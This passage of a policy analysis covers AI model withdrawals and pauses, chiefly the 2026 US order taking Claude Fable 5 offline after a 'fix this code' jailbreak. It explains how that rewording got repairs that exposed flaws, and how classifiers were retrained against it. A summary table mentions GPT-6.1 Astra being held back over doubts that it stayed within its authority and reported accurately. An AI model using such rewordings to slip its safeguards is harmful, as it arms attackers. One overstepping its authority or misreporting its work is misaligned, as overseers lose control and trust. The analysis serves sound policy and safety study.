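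Amodei says that no security or safety incident prompted the training delay. Sceptics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect that Anthropic simply missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The dates are some evidence against this. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, and gave protection against theft as the reason, in the filing for its share listing on 26 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If this was the same delay, as seems likely, Anthropic gave its reason before the planned November start had passed. But it could have known by then that it would miss that date, so the filing does not rule out the sceptics' explanation.

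### A senator's complaint about Gemma

In October 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of models for software developers, had invented news stories about her. She called this defamation rather than a harmless error, and said that companies should shut such models down until they can control them. On 31 October, according to VentureBeat, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It kept Gemma available through its API, which lets developers' own software use the model.

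Google said it wanted to prevent confusion, because non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use Google had never intended. This explanation has some merit, since a member of the public who types a question into a website is more likely to believe an invented scandal than a developer testing a program. The removal therefore reduced the chance of harm while keeping the model available to its intended users, although VentureBeat could not find out from Google whether it had saved their existing AI Studio projects.

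Google took Gemma off a website after a senator complained, but it did not make the model any more truthful. Gemma could still generate false stories about the senator through the API, or on the computer of anyone who had downloaded its published weights. Language models were already known to make things up, so the new fact was the senator's complaint. If Gemma had generated a false story about a crime by a private citizen, that person would have suffered the same wrong but probably could not have got the model taken off the website.

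### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users objected at once. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others liked its warmth and found the new model cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some people valued qualities of GPT-4o that GPT-5 lacked.

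OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it thought the model unsafe, so restoring it did not overrule a safety finding. Still, the protests showed only how much people wanted the model. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Whatever the courts decide, users who feel close to a chatbot are poorly placed to judge whether the closeness is good for them, and those it has harmed most may not take part in the debate.

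OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT*. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then it had given newer models more of the warmth that people missed and had let users adjust the models' tone.

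OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o may have worked because six months had given most people time to move to other models. OpenAI could wait because it did not regard the model as an urgent danger. If it had discovered in August that GPT-4o was harming many users, it would have faced the same protests with no time to prepare anyone.

| Decision | Evidence the developer had | Pressure it was under | What it did | What followed |
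|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test scores and user ratings, testers' doubts, then flattery in real use | Public complaints and ridicule | Released the update, then restored the previous version | OpenAI promised to let testers' judgement block releases |
| GPT-4o restored, August 2025 | Strong preference among some users | Protests, including from paying customers | Brought the model back for paying customers | The model stayed in ChatGPT for another six months |
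| Gemma, October 2025 | Invented stories about a senator; use by people who were not developers | A complaint from that senator | Removed the model from AI Studio and kept the API | The model could still produce falsehoods elsewhere |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | 0.1% of users chose it each day | Protests from the remaining users | Removed it from ChatGPT with two weeks' notice | OpenAI did not reverse the decision |
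| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | The Hugging Face break-in; competition | Released it with the strongest cyber functions limited to a few testers | OpenAI held back the next version 25 days later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Doubts about whether it stayed within its authority and reported accurately | A series of incidents; competition | Did not release it | UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December |
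| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Safety concerns about Google's most powerful model | Disclosure of three break-ins by Gemini | Restricted access | Google released other Gemini 4 models within weeks |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the standard for more capable models | New shareholders; criticism from safety researchers and protesters | Paused general release | Current models stayed on sale |

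### Why these were the easier decisions

In half of these cases, the developer held back or limited a new model that customers did not yet rely on. When a company withdrew a system already in use, users usually had a good substitute. ChatGPT users got back the version they had been using a week earlier, and developers could still reach Gemma through the API. Only the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 disrupted many people's habits, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

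None of the companies chose to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons when its customers had no comparable alternative. This doesn't prove that a developer never would, but a record of held-back releases is therefore weak evidence of how the same company would act if it found a dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals and banks were using every day.

The record also leaves out decisions to keep a system in use. A developer that discusses a worrying result and leaves the model running has no reason to announce that decision. The public learns of it only if somebody leaks it or the model later causes harm. Counting announced pauses would therefore make developers look more cautious than they are.

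### Critics, employees and recruits

Reputation can affect a decision long before anyone protests. Amodei claims that one company's good practices put pressure on others, and he bases this largely on his experience of recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it happens out of sight.

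Amodei has an interest in the answer, since this is his case for having founded the company. He acknowledges in the essay that his strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the effect on recruitment real and usually good, but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices. Rival companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. Someone could check this by asking people who turned down Anthropic what mattered to them.

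The effect of pressure from critics is hard to measure. The protest outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November came 11 days before Amodei's essay. If the training delay was the one in the October filing, Anthropic had decided on it weeks before the protest, but the protest could have influenced the release pause or the decision to publicise both. Researchers had been leaving Anthropic over a longer period, so their departures could have contributed to either delay. Losing people who know how to make models safe also does practical damage, regardless of press coverage.

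A developer that wants credit for caution may prefer visible steps that require little sacrifice to ones that require more. Anthropic's training delay was not obviously a small sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan. Staff time is a better sign of commitment than a statement, because employees can't use the same hours to build models.

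### Do markets punish caution?

Executives often assume that investors will punish a company for slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45, and Nolan's headline directly links the two events. The rise is very poor evidence against that assumption, because one day's price shows little about the effect of a delay.

Shares in other AI companies also rose that day, recovering from a sharp fall. Google's owner, Alphabet, gained more than 7% and the data-centre company CoreWeave almost 9%, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. In Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026), the Associated Press describes November's market swings as the sharpest in years. Anthropic's shares had also risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before anybody had read the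 essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

There was also good news about the company. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, credits the jump largely to rumours of a breakthrough in encryption and a Reuters report that an announcement was coming. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated alert, lists the training delay as bad news, but also mentions a high estimate of future revenue and the company's addition to a major share index, which requires some funds to buy its shares.

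The timing does not support the simple explanation either. The essay was published before trading began, and the shares opened about 7% higher. More than half of the day's rise therefore came after investors had already had a chance to react to the essay. If the filing of 26 October described the same delay, everyone who bought shares in the listing could have known about it. In that case, investors had less reason to react to the delay than to the pause on releases, which many headlines confused with the delay.

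Economists handle this problem with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved without the announcement, usually from its past relationship with the market, and subtract that from the actual change. Suppose Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the Nasdaq index, which rose 1.45% that day. The expected rise would be 2.9%, leaving 13 percentage points to explain. How unusual that is depends on how much the shares move on ordinary days. If the typical daily movement (the standard deviation) were 8%, chance alone would produce a gap that large, up or down, on about one day in ten. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before then, far too few to estimate either their relationship with the market or their typical daily movement.

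Even a perfect estimate would combine the effects of everything announced that day. Researchers reduce this problem by averaging over many announcements, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. With daily noise of 8%, they would need about 28 comparable announcements to distinguish a true effect of 3% from zero, and there aren't that many comparable delays by listed AI developers to study.

Product recalls in other industries provide enough cases to study. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, used event studies to examine recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. They found that companies that recalled products proactively lost more market value than those that responded more passively. They suggest that investors take a proactive recall as a sign that the problem is serious. Earlier findings are mixed.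 Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders' losses from drug and car recalls far exceeded the direct costs of the recalls, but Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car data and found little effect.

These studies give some support to the belief that investors punish caution, at least when a company recalls a product it has sold. The financial cost may be lower for a hosted AI model, which a provider can switch off without collecting anything from customers. The studies also apply poorly to Anthropic's training delay, which removed nothing from sale. Their explanation suggests why a company might stress, as Amodei did, that no incident prompted its decision. A developer that doesn't explain its reasons leaves investors to assume the worst, which may tempt it to delay or disguise a necessary withdrawal.

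Shareholders also differ in how much they can do about a decision they dislike. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so public investors cannot outvote them on those matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company had about $131 billion on hand, enough to withstand a bad month on the stock market. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Because Anthropic will need that much money, it can't ignore its investors for long, even if they can't outvote the founders.

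## What happened when the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from deciding for itself what to do with a model, as developers usually still can under pressure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone. The government let a related model, Mythos 5, partly return on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By these dates the interruption lasted 19 days, though journalists have reported anywhere from two weeks to 20 days.

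The Commerce Department has not published its order. Reporters have obtained copies, so its terms are fairly well known, but most accounts of the reasons for it come from officials and company sources who spoke anonymously.

### Worries before the release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to search their own software for flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the programme began with 12 launch partners and expanded to include a list of 111 more organisations that the administration approved. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

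One of the additions was SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company denies having any. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the episode damaged officials' trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Based on the Post's reporting, Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the order may already have been prepared.

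Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Still, the government had a chance to object to Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they raised no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who says officials approved the release. The second claim is stronger, and both come from sources close to Anthropic.

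Anthropic had also disclosed in its published model card that experts could get past some of the safeguards. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the card reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this jailbreak as universal.

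### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it wrote repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". It then took them several more manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could read the repair to learn where the flaw was. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

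Most of this description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic privately showed the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic is not paying her. But Anthropic chose her to review the report, and nobody else outside the dispute has published a reading of it to compare with hers.

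Amazon's reason for running the tests is less clear. A person familiar with the company's discussions told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the finding came up more by chance, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials suggested that Jassy tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models worried him.

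At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Their calls would make the evidence much stronger if all six companies had separate findings. Axios does not name the others, and some may have been repeating what they had heard about Amazon's findings.

### The order of 12 June

By Friday morning, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff were meeting about the model. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that a narrow jailbreak did not carry the risk of a universal one, and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

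Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in any country. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, because export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

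The letter restricted foreigners' access, but officials apparently wanted the models taken offline entirely. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official describes a call that night in which Amodei realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, Anthropic did not overreact by cutting off American customers too.

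### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck held talks with Lutnick and Cairncross over the weekend, but by Tuesday they had reached an impasse. Technical work continued under Chris Fall of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

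The US official who described Lutnick's call told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The various agency heads then approved the result one by one.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. When Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

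### Two accounts of one day

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on 13 June, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he declined. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

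A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denied that the government had begged, or even asked, and said it gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing any details of the threat.

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | What outsiders can check |
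|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened the way to operating a cyberweapon | It was narrow and gave nothing that other models would not | Moussouris has described Amazon's report; the NSA's check is secret |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | He asked for time and details and got a deadline | Nobody has published a record of the calls |
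| What evidence did the government share? | It had "proof" | It described one potential jailbreak verbally | The letter is unpublished; Anthropic says it gave no specifics |

Both sides may be describing the same calls accurately. Developers often need days or weeks to build and test a fix, so a demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Officials could call Amodei's answer a refusal, while Anthropic could say nobody had offered it a workable choice.

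Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the same statement, Anthropic says it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Its staff had also argued on the calls that other models could do the same thing, so they knew roughly what the technique was. But they could not know whether the NSA had found something worse, and if it had, officials left the company unable to fix it.

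### Did the technique unlock anything dangerous?

By 30 June, Anthropic had tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. The report included one demonstration of an exploit, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the capabilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

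These are Anthropic's own figures, but Moussouris also considers the behaviour ordinary defensive work that any capable model should do. The figures support the claim that Amazon's examples gave attackers almost no new help. An attacker who wanted only those results could have used Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not withdraw.

But Amazon's test could not show how much more the best model might do, because every model could do the task. The flaws were either publicly known or planted, and were evidently easy to find. Officials had reason to worry that a skilled attacker could give Fable 5 the code of a bank or a power company, ask it to fix everything, and read the repairs to find flaws that nobody else knows about. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so it might find flaws there that Haiku would miss.

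Testers could settle this by running the "fix this code" prompt on difficult code that none of the models had seen, and comparing Fable 5 with weaker models and with Mythos 5. If Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right that the jailbreak was minor. If it scored about as well as Mythos 5, a three-word prompt would have given users access to much of what Anthropic had built its safeguards to restrict. The NSA or CAISI may have run a similar test, but neither has published the results of one.

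About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) reports their argument that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That goes further than Anthropic's defence, which is that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model but the jailbreak did not give access to those abilities. If the signatories are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, but Anthropic also had less reason to keep Mythos from the public. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* notes that making this argument risks giving up the moral high ground.

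The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the finding as a way to obtain capabilities that the model is not supposed to provide, and by that measure the safeguard failed. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set the limit well below the point of danger.

### The safety margin and its cost

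Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching code for flaws. They also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, as what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards.

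With a wide margin, a trick that gets an attacker slightly past the classifiers should yield only harmless material. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique one of these tricks. The open letter's signatories recalled that security professionals had joked on launch day about how aggressive the protections were.

The margin also makes reports of jailbreaks harder to interpret. If a model refuses only dangerous requests, any successful jailbreak exposes something dangerous. When it also refuses many harmless ones, a jailbreak might be trivial or serious, and testers have to explore how far it goes to find out which. Officials who heard that somebody had broken through the safeguards of a model based on Mythos would naturally have feared that the jailbreak was serious.

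To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained another classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of trials behind the 99% figure. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who made about 70 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. The figure covers only this technique, so it does not apply to someone who finds a different wording.

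Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 a million requests a day, and 100 of these come from attackers using Amazon's technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attacks and an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests would stop 99 attacks and turn away about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack stopped. These numbers are invented, but attackers are probably rare enough among programmers for false positives to greatly outnumber attacks.

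Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest that a classifier could block the technique, contrary to her claim, but that blocking it would weaken the model for defenders, as she predicted. People who repair software use the same words as Amazon's researchers did, and a classifier can't detect why they are asking.

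False positives disrupt users less than flat refusals would, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 may not. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the new classifier may only change which model helps an attacker who wants no more than Amazon obtained. It adds protection only if the technique could get more from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says Amazon's report did not show. Either Anthropic accepted more false positives for little security benefit to satisfy the government, or the government's testers had reason to think the technique could do more than Amazon's examples showed.

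Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But an official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither comes from CAISI itself. The safeguards might have been strong by the industry's standards but still short of what the government wanted for this model.

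### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand to help test them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the relevant agencies, and let them test the repairs.
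- It will set up teams for joint research on the government's priorities and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June goes slightly further on one point. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter records a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. "Releases" could mean anything from giving advance notice to waiting for permission, and Anthropic's own list does not include a promise to wait.

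The promise to report jailbreaks quickly most directly addresses what went wrong. In June, a cabinet member learned of the problem from the head of another company, and Anthropic spent the next day responding to that company's account of it. Early access is less clearly a remedy because the government had already tested Fable 5 before its release. More testing might have uncovered the "fix this code" trick sooner, but the two sides could still have disagreed about whether it mattered.

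Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks and began forming a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It started drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. OpenAI was not among the named partners, which Fortune (2026) interprets as a possible sign of distrust between OpenAI and Anthropic.

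None of the four commitments requires Anthropic to withdraw a model or sets a deadline for repairs. If another company reported a similar jailbreak, officials would hear about it sooner and have better contacts at Anthropic, but they could face the same argument about whether the model should stay online while engineers fixed it.

### The case for acting fast

On 12 June, officials had a warning from one of the world's largest cloud companies, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the model failed. They reportedly also had the NSA's check and calls from several other companies. They did not yet have Anthropic's comparison with other models. Anthropic itself had spent two months telling them that Mythos-class models would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The model was available to a huge number of people, and an attacker could have started using the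 technique that night.

Withdrawal also did unusually little harm to the public. Few people could have come to depend on a model that had been out for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could restore access as quickly as it had removed it, whereas nobody could undo a foreign intelligence service's discovery of a serious flaw. In the invented example where the flaw takes two weeks to repair and no milder option is available, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of severe harm exceeds 7.5%. An official who had heard that the NSA considered the findings proof could in good faith have put the chance well above that.

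An unnamed source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This criticism has some merit. A company that calls its technology dangerous enough to withhold should expect to be asked for a short pause when a credible partner reports a way to exploit it, and Anthropic could have agreed without conceding that the report was right.

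The argument justifies a pause of a few days better than it justifies the order officials issued. Anthropic's classifiers could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could have temporarily sent every code-repair request there and left the rest of Fable 5 running. The published accounts of the calls mention only two options, fixing the jailbreak or removing the model. Keeping the details from Anthropic also didn't help if officials wanted a quick repair.

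Haste also became harder to justify as time passed. Comparing a few other models on Amazon's examples should take days at most, so officials needed a better reason to keep Fable 5 offline in the third week than on the first night. CAISI and the NSA may have given them one by rejecting Anthropic's early repairs. Nobody has published what those repairs lacked, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra time offline improved safety.

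Withdrawing the models also took tools away from defenders. Defense One (2026) relays a report that the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing. If officials had taken a few days to plan, they could have exempted their own security testers.

### Evidence, politics and time pressure

Officials had evidence for treating the warning as urgent. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's technique worked, and the government reportedly had the NSA look at it before acting. If the official who spoke to Axios is right, the repairs were also based on testing, and CAISI and the NSA sent Anthropic back to do more.

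Time pressure best explains why the process was so cursory. The administration issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's call. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from several agencies joined the calls, but a formal review would have required them to write down the evidence and consider alternatives. The 90-minute deadline also left Anthropic no time to test its claim about other models and show officials the results.

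The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organisations, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Including it makes more sense if officials also worried about who those organisations were. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who says the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The NSA also reportedly pushed for controls before the release, which is consistent with this concern. So is the decision to bring back Mythos 5 first, despite its weaker safeguards, but only for approved US organisations.

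Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* reports, citing a person close to Anthropic, that the letter mentions neither China nor SK Telecom. Reuters reports that the letter does cite a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which could include China's.

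Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports yet another reason from an official, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing Fable 5. If the condition was a serious part of the decision, Sacks's statement that the ball was in Anthropic's court was at best incomplete.

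Politics is hardest to separate from other motives in the government's decision to restrict only Anthropic. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. The treatment of OpenAI gives this technical explanation some support. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, yet on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The administration was evidently becoming more cautious about powerful models in general.

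There are also signs of hostility. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have worsened the dispute. Her politics have no bearing on whether "fix this code" is a dangerous prompt. Sacks insists that the earlier feuds played no part. People who already distrust a company may also assume the worst about an ambiguous finding without intending to punish the company, and documents are unlikely to show how much that happened here.

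The motives for ending the controls are just as mixed. By late June, Anthropic had better safeguards, but it had also promised closer cooperation, and Lutnick mentioned both in his letter. Allies were complaining that they had lost access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly even if it thought the government's technical demands were excessive. The government might have lifted the controls on the same day if Anthropic had offered a weaker classifier and stronger promises, or a stronger classifier and weaker promises.

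In July, Kessler described the controls as a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models, according to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to meet a standard that did not yet exist. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that developers may delay releases and customers may avoid American models if the government can suspend them without notice under unpublished requirements. By October, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that another suspension was possible, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

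## What happens when a government wants to keep using a doubtful system?

The US government, which forced Fable 5 offline, is also a heavy user of AI. In 2025, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). An official who withdraws a tool from their own agency, unlike one who orders a company to withdraw a product, loses the tool and may have to explain why the agency adopted it. Three successive administrations have pressed agencies to use more AI. Brookings finds that agencies' cautious culture pushes somewhat the other way, since staff often prefer familiar methods.

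### The rule for federal agencies

The main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued it on 3 April 2025. The memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI quickly but requires safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as people's rights, health, safety, or access to jobs and public services. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and screening applicants for federal jobs. Because the label applies to the use, the same chatbot might be high-impact when it helps decide who gets public housing but not when it drafts the office newsletter.

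For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce the risks;
- assess its likely effects, have somebody in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor it for faults and harm after deployment;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
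- offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

These rules govern procedure. OMB recognises that attackers can manipulate AI, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not specifically require red-teaming. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending it questions, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. An agency could therefore complete all seven steps and still know little about how the system behaves under attack.

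Agencies had 365 days to comply. After 3 April 2026, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. They must also stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to continue.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and review the waiver every year. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is a conflict of interest. Some agencies have set a stricter standard. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

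M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its high-impact rules. The president has pushed for speed in that field. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies. M-25-21 also gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system cannot rely on the memorandum alone to make an agency stop using it.

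### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial count based on OMB's data, found that agencies reported completing pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 and having an established appeal process for 16. They answered neither question for about 71% of the uses.

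An agency may have done the work but left the entry blank, and some of the 445 uses were not yet deployed. The count also does not include later updates. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445, has since filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

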